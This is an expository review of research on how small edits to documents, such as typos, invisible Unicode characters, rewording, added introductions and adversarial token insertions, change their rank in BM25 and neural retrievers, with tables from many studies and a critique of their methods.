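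For the attack in the last column of the table, Li and colleagues gave a language model the question and the document and asked it to write an addition that would make the document rank lower. Instead, Recall@50 rose for all seven retrievers, and Recall@25 for Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.358 to 0.397. Li and colleagues attribute this to language models' tendency to write relevant text even when told not to. Fluent additions that stay on topic therefore look safe, and may even help. But the model had seen the question and may have repeated some of its words, which an ordinary editor would do only by chance. The experiment also did not cover fluent additions that are off topic, such as a cookie notice.

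The harmful tokens looked like fragments of program code. The biology article, which is about growth and ageing, ended with names such as "dispatchEvent", "ArgumentOutOfRangeException" and "Javadoc", mixed with pieces of ordinary words. Such text can end up on a page by accident, for example when a script fails and prints an error message or when text extraction picks up code along with the article. This is the most plausible way an accident could resemble the attack. However, the attackers picked these tokens from a huge number of possible combinations, so a real error message might not have the same effect. Adding real error messages to the same documents would show whether any programming text does harm in a biology article or only certain strings do.

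### Earlier demotion attacks

Researchers had shown years earlier that changing a few words can push a document down the rankings. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) attacked three older neural rankers, DRMM, Duet and KNRM. Each ranker ordered 50 candidates per query, and the attack replaced one, three or five words in relevant documents ranked in the top five. On passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of web text, the strongest version of the attack pushed a document below the following average number of irrelevant ones.

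| Words replaced | DRMM | Duet | KNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 14.6 | 21.4 |

Some of the replacements look like changes an editor could easily make for style. In a passage about the causes of cardiovascular disease, changing a single word to "disorder" lowered its rank by eight places for a query about the causes of heart disease. The attack found this change by trying many replacements, so the example shows that harmless-looking edits can lower a passage's rank, but not that they often do.

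Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, attacked a BERT-based reranker that ordered 100 candidates. They added words to the start of documents from the top half of the ranking. Three tokens sent short passages to about the last six places on average. Five tokens moved longer web pages down by around 80 places, and a single token moved them down by 46. Seven tokens caused more than 90% of the largest possible change in rank.

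These falls are far larger than those in Li and colleagues' experiments, but Wang and colleagues had a much easier task because they knew the query and had full access to the model, while Li and colleagues had neither. The difference suggests that edits do the most damage when they are fitted to a particular query and model, which benign edits never are. The measures also differ, since a fall of 80 places among 100 candidates is a change within a reranker's list, whereas Li and colleagues counted documents that dropped out of the top 25 or 50 of a whole collection.

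Wang and colleagues found that the same words kept turning up in attacks on unrelated queries, especially "acceptable", along with others such as "competition" and "rayon". Adding the five most frequent words to every top-ranked document, without tailoring them to the query, lowered the documents by 83 places on average. A model may therefore have learned to rank documents lower for certain everyday words, which a writer could use without knowing their effect. But the test put all five words together at the start of the document, the most sensitive position in the study, so one "acceptable" in the middle of a normal sentence may do nothing.

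Attacks that raise a document's rank are also relevant, because undoing such an edit lowers the rank again. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) took the word closest to a query's overall meaning and substituted it for the most similar word in a document. This moved 31–54% of documents up, and the average gain was two to seven places, depending on the reranker and the set of queries. An editor who changed that word back to the near-synonym would lose the same places. Documents ranked roughly 40th to 80th out of 100 moved up most often, so a reranker's middle places may be less stable than its top ones. The study has no random-word control, so any change of word may have caused part of this movement.

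### Random edits for comparison

Raval and Verma did include a control, in which they replaced a randomly chosen word with the most similar word in the collection. Across the three rankers and two datasets, this moved 50–67% of relevant documents by at least one place, but only 0–2% by five or more. The strongest attack, also limited to one word, moved every document, 11–89% of them by five places or more. A casual change of wording can therefore often change a document's rank, but rarely by much, and a one-place move matters only if the document is right at the cutoff.

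Wang and colleagues added random tokens in the same number and positions as the tokens they had deliberately chosen. The random tokens changed rank much less on both of their datasets.

Gupta provides the clearest comparison for dense retrievers. Each attack started with a string of filler characters and changed it one character at a time, while a control made the same kind of change at random. The table gives averages for a collection of 5,183 scientific documents and two retrievers.

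| | E5: similarity to query | E5: rank | BGE-base: similarity to query | BGE-base: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler string before changes | 0.737 | 1,803 | 0.571 | 3,015 |
| After random changes | 0.743 | 1,436 | 0.575 | 2,804 |
| After chosen changes | 0.902 | 1 | 0.865 | 1.2 |

Chosen changes raised the average similarity by 0.165 for E5 and 0.294 for BGE-base, while random changes raised it by 0.006 and 0.004, in line with the theory. But the control covers only meaningless strings, whereas random changes to a real document can destroy the words that made it relevant.

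*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) tests how random changes to real content affect ranking. The experiment replaced 30% of the tokens in each query's top-ranked document with random ones and added the altered copy to the collection. With the dense retriever SimLM, the copy reached the top 10 for only 10–22% of queries and the top 50 for 22–40%, depending on the dataset. The original document stayed in the collection but could push the copy down by only one place, so the drop came mostly from the random tokens. Careful editing wouldn't replace 30% of a text with random tokens, although a very bad scan might garble as much.

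Meaningless additions that leave the content alone seem to do much less harm. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), which is not an attack study, tested such additions as a control. Its main experiment put a label in front of each chunk to show where the chunk belonged in the document. The control used shuffled labels of the same format and length, which gave no accurate information about the chunk. On Wikipedia articles, the shuffled labels left a variant of nDCG@10 unchanged at 0.403. On a second collection, QASPER, they lowered it by about 7%, from 0.117 to 0.109, while correct labels raised it to 0.125. Every chunk received a label, so part of the effect may have cancelled out, as it would with a site-wide template. A single page could lose more if it gained a meaningless header and its rivals did not.

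In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) added text to documents to influence the language model that reads the search results, rather than to change retrieval, and measured the effect on the documents' embeddings. The median cosine similarity between a document's embeddings before and after the addition was 0.93, compared with 0.47 for two arbitrary documents. They conclude that the additions barely affect the embedding and that a query that retrieved the original would generally retrieve the edited version too.

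That conclusion holds for whether the edited document still resembles the original, but it is less secure for whether a document near the cutoff is still retrieved. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 0.38 radians, more than the 0.3 at which random shifts removed most documents in the earlier example. Real additions may not move embeddings in random directions, though, so only rerunning the queries would show how many documents dropped out of the results.

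## Experiments with typos, punctuation, spacing and characters

A doubled space or an invisible character makes no difference to a reader, but it can change the tokens a retriever scores, because the tokenizer (the program that cuts a text into tokens) works from the exact characters in the file. Most experiments with such changes measure how well language models answer questions or how much similarity an embedding model assigns to two texts. The few that measure search results damage the text more than an ordinary edit would.

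### How an invisible change reaches the model

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of character strings. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into several, so a misspelled word often breaks into fragments. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). If the space moves one letter to the right ("güns ayısı"), the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, produces "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", and that of Llama 3.2 produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". Neither list contains the word for "count", but both contain "ay" and "ısı", the Turkish words for "moon" and "heat".

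Less visible changes work the same way. Unless a model lowercases its input first, "Apple" and "apple" are usually different tokens. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a word at the start of a text has a different token from the same word in mid-sentence. An accented "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" also look the same but are different characters. A soft hyphen marks where a word may break and is visible only if the line ends there. Zero-width characters are never visible. Some mark possible line breaks in languages such as Thai, and others join several symbols into one emoji.

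Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 tokenizers. Eleven keep zero-width characters as tokens, one keeps them as raw bytes, and two remove or replace them. Ten don't convert different encodings of the same character to a single form.

The researchers then trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and asked them easy multiple-choice questions. Typos, look-alike letters, spacing errors and similar noise lowered accuracy by an average of 15% in English and 21% in four other languages. Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, lowered accuracy by 53%. But the questions were as short as "The capital of France is", so one change affected a much larger share of the text than it would in a document. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* similarly notes that one altered token matters more in a short query than in a long one.

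Word-based retrieval is vulnerable too. If a document spells a query word with a Cyrillic "а", BM25 treats it as a different word, as it would a typo. Standard programs can also split the same text into words differently. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) tested three programs for analysing text collections on a short sentence with emojis and look-alike letters. A person would count 8 items in the sentence, but the programs counted 9, 13 and 13.

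*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 edits, most of which keep the meaning, and gives early results for some of them. A doubled space turned some of a language model's correct answers into wrong ones. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers on each model but left average accuracy almost unchanged, because the edit fixed about as many answers as it broke. Recall@k can likewise stay stable when an edit drops some relevant pages from search results and brings in others.

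### What Unicode normalization repairs

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, also defines normalization forms, which convert different encodings of a text into one. NFC merges characters that should always look the same, such as the two versions of "é". NFKC also replaces variants that look different but stand for the same basic character, such as full-width letters, but neither form repairs everything in the table.

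| Change in the text | NFC | NFKC | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "é" stored as "e" plus an accent | Repairs it | Repairs it | |
| Full-width or decorative letters, superscripts | No effect | Converts most to plain characters | |
| Missing accent ("cafe" for "café") | No effect | No effect | Remove accents everywhere |
| Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | No effect | No effect | Table of look-alike letters |
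| Zero-width space or soft hyphen | No effect | No effect | Delete these characters |
| Curly instead of straight quotation marks | No effect | No effect | Replace one kind with the other |
| Doubled spaces or different case | No effect | No effect | Collapse spaces, lowercase the text |

NFKC can also destroy information, for example by turning "10²" into "102". *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for scanned books, therefore uses NFC for the text it keeps and NFKC only for comparing passages. A separate step removes the zero-width spaces that scanning software sometimes adds.

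Studies of programs that detect AI-written text use a fuller clean-up. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) replaces look-alike letters using a table, straightens quotation marks, removes accents and all invisible formatting characters, and collapses spaces. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a similar process on documents with zero-width characters inserted. The documents shared no three-character sequences with the originals before cleaning, but 97% matched them byte for byte afterwards.

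Look-alike letters were harder to repair. A table of 47 pairs caught 62% of the substituted characters, and Unicode's much longer list caught 98%. But using the longer list on clean text caused four of nine detectors to wrongly flag more human writing.

A retrieval system needs to apply the same clean-up to documents and queries. If it removes accents from its index but not from queries, it creates the mismatch that the clean-up was meant to prevent. If the clean-up produces identical token sequences for the original and edited text, the edit can't change the embedding, whichever model computes it.

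### SAGE and its damaged documents

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, came closest to testing the effect of damaged text on retrieval. They took the documents of BEIR, a standard collection of 18 retrieval datasets, and made 18 altered copies of each. Six of the copies came from these transformations:

| Transformation | What it does | Intended effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitalisation | Capitalises a random 25% of characters | None |
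| Character deletion | Removes every tenth character | None |
| Numerization | Replaces e, i, a and o with 3, 1, 4 and 0 | None |
| Sentence shuffling | Puts the sentences in random order | Changes it |
| Word shuffling | Puts all the words in random order | Changes it |
| Negation toggling | Switches statements between positive and negative | Changes it |

Another six copies had placeholder text ("lorem ipsum") added at the beginning, middle or end, equal to 15% or 50% of the document's length. The last six had 15% or 50% of the text removed from the same positions. The retrieval score is nDCG@10 with the altered copies divided by nDCG@10 without them, combined over all the alterations with a harmonic mean. The table also includes a "robustness" score, which does not measure retrieval.

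| Method | Retrieval score | "Robustness" score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.457 | 0.243 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.426 | 0.011 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 0.417 | 0.319 |
| Voyage voyage-3-large | 0.411 | 0.229 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.389 | 0.070 |
| BM25 | 0.240 | 0.283 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that even the best model keeps only 45.7% of its effectiveness under noise. Their test differs from ordinary editing in several ways, so the result may not apply to ordinary edits. If it did, such edits would very often hide pages from search by accident.

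The damage is severe. English words average about five letters, so deleting every tenth character damages about half of them. Numerization changes nearly every word, turning "retrieval" into "r3tr13v4l", for example. Removing half of a document or reversing its claims isn't a benign edit, since the document should then rank differently for some queries.

Goel and colleagues added the altered copies to the collection and kept the originals, so the collection grew to 19 times its original size and each original competes with altered versions of itself. Suppose only the original counts as relevant, as in BEIR's own labels, and it ranked first before the copies were added. If three copies overtake it, it falls to fourth place and nDCG@10 drops from 1 to 0.43, even though nobody edited the document and it is still in the top ten. A model that ignores random capitals would give the original and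 the capitalised copy almost the same score, which makes such crowding more likely, so the test can penalise the robustness it is meant to measure.

The same problem affects the comparison with BM25. Shuffling words or sentences doesn't change a BM25 score, so those copies tie with the original. Removing text can raise the score. If a 100-word document of average length loses half its text but keeps all three occurrences of a query word, the word's contribution to the score rises from 1.57 to 1.76 times its rarity weight. BM25's 0.240 may therefore partly reflect copies displacing the original in the results, and it doesn't show that typos hide more pages under BM25 than under embeddings.

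The harmonic mean also weights the worst result heavily. Seventeen ratios of 0.9 and one of 0.04 would average 0.41, close to the scores of the embedding models. Separate figures for each alteration would show whether capital letters hurt retrieval at all or whether a few extreme alterations caused most of the loss.

The "robustness" score of 0.011 for text-embedding-3-small comes from a test without queries, which compares each document with altered versions of itself and with its summary. The correct ranking puts the versions with damaged characters closest to the original, the summary next, and the versions with changed meaning last. The main text defines the score as the share of documents that meet all three pairwise conditions, while the appendix averages the shares that meet each one. Under either definition, a model that is barely sensitive to sentence order will usually fail two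 of the three conditions, because it rates the shuffled document as nearly identical to the original. This weakness in judging meaning would not hide a page from search, and the 0.011 does not mean that only 1.1% of search results survived.

SAGE's insertion test is more informative about benign edits. When added text lengthens a document by a share p, Goel and colleagues expected the old and new versions to have a similarity of 1 / (1 + p), which is 0.87, 0.67 and 0.50 for additions of 15%, 50% and 100%. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the measured similarities and these values. A model whose embeddings did not change would score 0.68, and the five embedding models scored between 0.70 and 0.81 on six collections. If their similarities were above the expected values, which is much more likely than below, the average similarity was between 0.87 and 0.98.

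Large amounts of meaningless text therefore moved many embeddings only moderately. Such additions may still hide a page, because random shifts in this range could remove most documents from the results in the earlier worked example.

### Names, fields and spaces

Lighter changes seem to have smaller effects. In *Practical RAG Evaluation*, Dallaire (2025) used queries for works by a given author on a given topic. Dallaire defined the name margin as the query's similarity to the correct document minus its similarity to the closest document on the same topic by a different author. Dallaire then altered the author's name or its place in the text and measured how the average margin changed, using about 100 queries per language and 15 runs.

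| Change | OpenAI, English | Voyage, English | OpenAI, French | Voyage, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case and punctuation of names | −3.0% | −7.4% | −3.4% | −12.6% |
| Accents removed (French text only) | 0.0% | 0.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Different accent encodings and unusual spaces | −6.9% | −15.1% | −7.9% | +1.7% |
| Initials instead of first names | −11.0% | −8.5% | −10.7% | −18.0% |
| "Author:" label removed | −3.0% | +15.7% | +6.1% | +18.1% |
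| Author field moved to the front | +8.4% | −6.2% | +21.8% | +8.4% |

Dallaire reports that light changes typically changed the margin by less than 12%, although a few values in the table are higher. Even a 15% fall leaves most of the margin, so on average the correct document stayed ahead. Moving the author field or removing its label often had a larger effect than changing case or accents, but usually increased the margin. A template redesign can therefore affect an embedding more than a punctuation correction does, and it may help or harm retrieval.

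Another of Dallaire's tests works as a test of typos because the competing documents had the correct author's name with one or two letters changed. They were therefore nearly copies of the correct document with a typo in the name. The remaining margin was 24–36% of the original, so a small typo in a name reduced similarity about a quarter to a third as much as a completely different name did.

Adding spaces around a word affects only some embedding models. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, added spaces before and after single words and measured how well the embeddings matched human judgments of word similarity. The spaces made no difference for two models with BERT-style tokenizers, and practically none for Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. They affected the models from OpenAI and Voyage and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On one test, a leading space lowered the correlation with human judgments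 from 0.72 to 0.55 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On another, it raised the correlation from 0.29 to 0.50 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

Ranjan's explanation is that BERT-style tokenizers strip the spaces, while the others make a leading space part of the token. That changes the whole input when the input is a single word, but it would change only the first token or two of a document, so the effect there should be much smaller. Ranjan did not test doubled spaces inside a text. Neither Ranjan nor Dallaire measured whether a document changed rank in a collection.

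### Sticky tokens

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary distort embeddings far more than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) call these sticky tokens in *Sticking to the Mean*. Adding one to a sentence several times moves the sentence's similarity to other sentences towards a fixed value, whatever the sentences mean. That value is the average similarity between the embeddings of the model's own tokens, about 0.8 for sentence-t5-base. The Romanian word "lucrarea" has this effect on that model, whereas "and" has much less effect.

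To find sticky tokens, Chen and colleagues inserted eight copies of each candidate at the beginning of sentences, at the end or in random places. They found 868 sticky tokens in 40 embedding models. About 7% are special markers, such as the one that ends a text, and 22% contain characters outside the English alphabet. The rest include ordinary words, such as "human" and "carpet" for e5-base and "photographed" for sentence-t5-base.

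The researchers then tested retrieval after adding sticky tokens to texts and, for comparison, after adding the same number of random tokens from the same vocabulary. The added tokens equalled 10% of a text's length and came at its beginning or end. The table gives results for 6 of the 11 models on two collections of scientific and medical texts. Scores are nDCG@10, the benchmark's usual measure, multiplied by 100.

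| Model | SciFact: original | Random tokens | Sticky tokens | NFCorpus: original | Random tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| instructor-base | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 79.6 | 79.7 | 72.6 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 34.5 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 75.2 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 33.2 |
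| e5-base | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 37.1 |

Sticky tokens cut the score of sentence-t5-base on NFCorpus by more than half, while random tokens barely changed it. Stray text can therefore do as much damage as an attack, even when nobody has tailored it to a query or document. But the effect depends heavily on the model. Sticky tokens did almost no harm to e5-base and bge-base-en-v1.5. Larger models were not reliably safer, since gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct was among the more vulnerable.

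The random tokens are at least as relevant to benign edits, because they provide a control that Li and colleagues lacked for their attack. Chen and colleagues added random tokens that lengthened texts about as much as that attack did. The average score of the 11 models fell by 1.1 points on SciFact, by 2.0 on a third collection, ArguAna, and by less than 0.1 on NFCorpus. For e5-mistral-7b-instruct, whose Recall@50 fell by about a tenth under Li and colleagues' attack, random tokens lowered the score slightly on one collection and raised it on the other two. The two studies' collections and measures differ, but these results suggest that most of the attack's damage came from the choice of tokens, not from adding ten of them.

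The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues appear to have added tokens throughout each collection, which may have cancelled out some of the effect, whereas Li and colleagues changed only the relevant documents. Another limit is that a sticky token could move a single page up or down the ranking, since it would lower a similarity above the model's fixed value and raise one below it.

It is unclear how often real pages contain harmful sticky tokens. An article that uses the word "human" once is very different from a sentence with eight copies of it. It is easier to see how special markers might cause harm by accident. In the T5 models, which include the two most affected ones in the table, the marker that ends a text is spelled the same as the HTML tag that closes struck-through text. If a faulty extractor leaves HTML tags in a page, the tokenizer may read that tag as the marker.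 Chen and colleagues don't report how much of the damage came from such markers and how much from ordinary words.

Invisible characters could cause similar trouble. The sticky tokens listed for two versions of SimCSE, an older family of embedding models, include some that look garbled because of how the tokenizer writes particular bytes. When decoded, these include the soft hyphen, the zero-width space and an invisible mark that sets text direction. A document converted from a typeset file can contain hundreds of soft hyphens, one in every long word. Chen and colleagues did not run retrieval tests on these two models, so the effect on such a document's rank remains unmeasured.

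## Changes to wording, order and length

Editors correct grammar, rephrase sentences, move paragraphs, cut text and add introductions without thinking about search. These edits change a document's BM25 score only if they alter its word counts or length. A neural model also takes word order into account, so moving or rephrasing a sentence can change the document's score even if every query word remains.

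### Scoring a text before and after an edit

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, ran the first large controlled study of these effects. Each test compares two versions of a text, d₁ and d₂, for the same query q. If R is the ranker's score, the effect for one pair is

eff(q, d₁, d₂) = 1 if R(q, d₁) − R(q, d₂) > δ; −1 if R(q, d₁) − R(q, d₂) < −δ; 0 otherwise

A test's result is the average effect over all pairs. It equals the share of pairs where d₁ scored clearly higher minus the share where d₂ did, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

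The threshold δ filters out score changes that are too small to matter. For each ranker, MacAvaney and colleagues scored 100 candidates per query and set δ to the median score gap between adjacent documents in the top 10. A change just larger than δ would therefore move a document past its neighbour about half the time.

The table gives results for BM25 and three neural rankers. BERT and T5 are rerankers that use the language models of those names. EPIC processes the query and the document separately, as a dense retriever does. Positive numbers mean the edited version tended to score higher.

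| Edit | BM25 | EPIC | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words and punctuation removed | 0.00 | −0.94 | +0.18 | −0.83 |
| Sentences put in random order | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the end of a relevant passage | −0.18 | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Sentence corrected to sound fluent | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Formal instead of informal wording | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
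| Summary instead of full article (CNN) | +0.37 | +0.45 | +0.16 | −0.64 |
| Summary instead of full article (Daily Mail) | −0.02 | +0.52 | −0.15 | −0.68 |

Removing punctuation and stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") had the largest effect. Each result is the share of passages scored clearly higher after the change minus the share scored clearly lower, so EPIC's −0.94 means that it scored at least 94% of the passages clearly lower. BERT's overall result was +0.18, but it was +0.34 for irrelevant passages and −0.26 for relevant ones. Few editors would make this change, but programs that prepare text for word-based search often do. A search team that keeps this step when it moves to a neural ranker could make its results worse even if no one edits a page.

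Fluency corrections usually helped or made no clear difference. EPIC's scores differed by no more than δ for 3,124 of the 5,069 pairs. Together with the result of +0.19, this implies that about 29% of the corrections clearly raised the score and about 10% clearly lowered it. Correcting grammar can therefore lower a text's score, even though the query in these tests was a phrase that both versions contained. But each text was only a sentence long, so the same correction should matter less in a full page.

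Adding an irrelevant sentence to relevant passages lowered their BM25 scores, as BM25's length correction implies, but raised their neural scores more often than it lowered them. Relevant additions could lower neural scores: when MacAvaney and colleagues appended questions that a language model had generated to match the passage, T5's result was −0.47. The fluent additions in Li and colleagues' failed attack raised recall, so T5's drop may come from appending a list of questions instead of prose.

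Shortening a document had no consistent effect. For the same Daily Mail articles, EPIC tended to score the summary higher than the full text, while T5 tended to score the full text higher. A cut that helps a page under one ranker could therefore hurt it under another.

These results show which of two versions of a text a model scores higher, not how far an edited page falls in rank. If neighbouring documents near the top of a ranking are δ apart in score, losing slightly more than δ drops the tenth document out of the top ten, but the first would have to lose more than 10δ. BERT and T5 also score only the candidates that an earlier stage has found. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

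### Short texts, early answers and exact names

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, ran similar paired tests on six dense retrievers. They took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, and turned the facts into questions such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?" For each question, exactly one sentence in the article contained both the subject's name and the answer. They then built 250 pairs of documents for each test. Both documents in a pair contained the answer, but the retrievers tended to score one higher.

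| Scored higher | Scored lower | Benign edit with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end | Adding an introduction above the answer |
| Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence followed by the rest of the article | Adding background information |
| Name in the same form as in the query | Name in a longer form | Writing out "US" as "United States" |
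| Other sentences repeat the name | Other sentences don't contain the name | Replacing a repeated name with "she" or "the company" |

Several of these edits are commonly recommended for good writing. The same paper cites work by Usuha and colleagues (2024) in which adding a relevant sentence to a document lowered its rank, so an edit that makes a page more useful can also lower its rank.

The results don't show how far a document would fall in the ranking. Fayyaz and colleagues report t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. These measure how reliable a difference is, but not how large it is relative to the margin. For short names, the statistic was 14.4 for Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, another retriever. With 250 pairs, the average differences were therefore about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow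 a normal distribution, the document with the matching name scored higher in about 82% of pairs for Contriever and 85% for Dragon+.

Another test combined several of these preferences. One document repeated the subject's name twice and then mentioned the subject in a sentence without the answer. The other contained the answer among eight sentences from an unrelated article. The six retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4–2.4% of pairs. Two additional models did little better: ColBERTv2, which stores an embedding for every token, reached 7.6%, and the larger ReasonIR-8B reached 8.0%, or 20 of 250 pairs. The document with the answer was still usable despite the unrelated sentences, since GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given it.

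An ordinary edit would rarely produce such a pair, because writers seldom surround an answer with eight sentences about a different subject, and the competing document is artificial. The figures below 10% therefore don't measure how often edits hide pages. The closest ordinary case is a long page that covers many subjects, especially if the system computes a single embedding for the whole page.

Length can also affect embeddings regardless of content. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes an experiment on 20,000 comments cut to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. As the texts grew from 10 to 150 words, a measure of how similar the comments were to one another rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with the embedding model BGE, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with another model, mpnet. In some models, lengthening a text moves its embedding towards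 the centre of the collection. This could raise or lower the text's score for a particular query, but the experiment included no queries.

### What a new introduction costs

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measures how retrieval quality depends on where the answer appears in a document. The researchers took 13,902 educational web texts of 500 to 1,024 words and generated questions about the first, middle or last third of each. The table gives nDCG@10, multiplied by 100.

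| Model | Answer in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Voyage voyage-3-large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 88.0 |
| bge-m3 (one embedding per text) | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| ColBERTv2 | 88.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

Three of the four single-embedding models typically show a moderate loss of 5–9% when the answer is in the last third of the text rather than the first, and NV-Embed-v2 shows none. A new introduction would usually move an answer by less than two thirds of the text. The comparison uses different questions for each third, so some of the gap could come from the questions themselves. However, BM25 and the rerankers were almost unaffected, which suggests that the questions about later parts were not much harder.

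The loss may be larger in longer documents. On *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that links each query to a specific passage in a document, the nDCG@10 of one model, gte-multilingual-base, fell from 61 for the shortest documents (up to 512 tokens) to 32 for the longest (up to 2,048). Longer documents are also harder for reasons other than position. But *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026), which summarises the benchmark's results for ten models, reports that position bias was widespread and grew with document length.

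Chunking limits this effect, because an answer can move down only within its chunk. If chunks have a fixed number of tokens, a new introduction may even push an answer from the end of one chunk to the start of the next, where it could score higher.

Inserting text and comparing the embeddings before and after is closer to an actual edit. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran did this with placeholder text in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), a year before they published SAGE. They used 200 texts from each of five sources, including medical papers, essays and product reviews. The table groups models by how they represent word order and gives the average cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings after an addition equal to 20% of the text.

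| How the model represents word order | Added at the start | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed code for each position (APE) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotations that depend on position (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty for distance between words (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Adding text at the start moves the embedding by 0.48, 0.61 and 0.20 radians. The first two are well above the 0.3 at which random shifts removed most documents in the earlier worked example. But a real introduction is about the same subject as the page, so it should move the embedding less than placeholder text does, and perhaps towards the query.

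Deletions did less damage than insertions. Removing half of the sentences from the middle left a median similarity of 0.95. Removing half from the beginning gave a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing half from the end.

The start of a text usually contains its main points, which might explain these results without any position bias. To check this, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and estimated how much each one contributed to the embedding. Earlier sentences still tended to contribute more, but the correlation between position and contribution was between −0.08 and −0.13, so position explained less than 2% of the variation in sentences' contributions.

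Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) found that document embeddings matched the first tenth of a document best, even after training on text samples drawn without regard to their position. This suggested that the bias was intrinsic to models trained on web documents. Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested the role of training data in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* They trained eight models on questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles, or on an even mix, with about 41,000 examples each time. When trained on one position, every model did best on answers near it, whatever the model's design.

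Training on the even mix reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%. For ModernBERT-base, the gap between its best and worst positions was 43% of the best score after training on beginnings and 9% after training on the even mix, while average nDCG@10 rose from 0.466 to 0.516. The models had slight biases before this training, so the result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it shows that later training can override such a bias. Common training collections such as MS MARCO have most of their answers near the start. A retriever trained on answers near the end would instead score a page lower if a new appendix left the answer further from the end.

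Real edits often fall in the places where retrieval is sensitive to changes. *Re3* (2024), a study of how scientific papers change between versions, found that authors revised the beginnings and ends of papers most. On average, there were 18 sentence edits for every 100 sentences in the original, and 11 of those edits changed facts or claims. The remaining 7 or so give a rough idea of how much benign editing a revised paper contains.

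Bian and colleagues provide some evidence that retrieval still works after real revisions. They compared versions of 116 Wikipedia articles. Many chunks changed between versions, but their system found the evidence for 95–98% of answerable questions, depending on language and chunker. The system used the dense mode of bge-m3, one of the models that did worse on later answers in the table above.

This test was easy because the system searched only one batch of Wikipedia articles at a time and could return several chunks. The figures also combine old and new versions, so they don't give an exit rate. But the combined figures would probably be lower if ordinary revisions often hid an answer from this retriever.

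### Edits that reverse the meaning

A retriever that is less sensitive to small edits is less likely to hide a page by accident, but it may also miss small edits that change the meaning, such as adding "not". In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) tested how well models rank two documents that differ only by a negation. Most did no better than random ordering. Rerankers that process the query and document together did best, followed by models that compare token embeddings. Models that compare one embedding per text were among the worst.

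Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, explain this by the way embeddings combine meanings. Training brings texts on the same subject close together, which pushes the embedding of a phrase towards a scaled sum of the embeddings of its parts:

**e**(x₁x₂) ≈ (**e**(x₁) + **e**(x₂)) / ‖**e**(x₁) + **e**(x₂)‖

If a text's embedding is roughly the sum of its word vectors, word order barely affects it, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up almost in the same place. One argument, which draws on an earlier proof about models that match images with text, is that no fixed gap in cosine similarity can separate all such pairs from harmless paraphrases.

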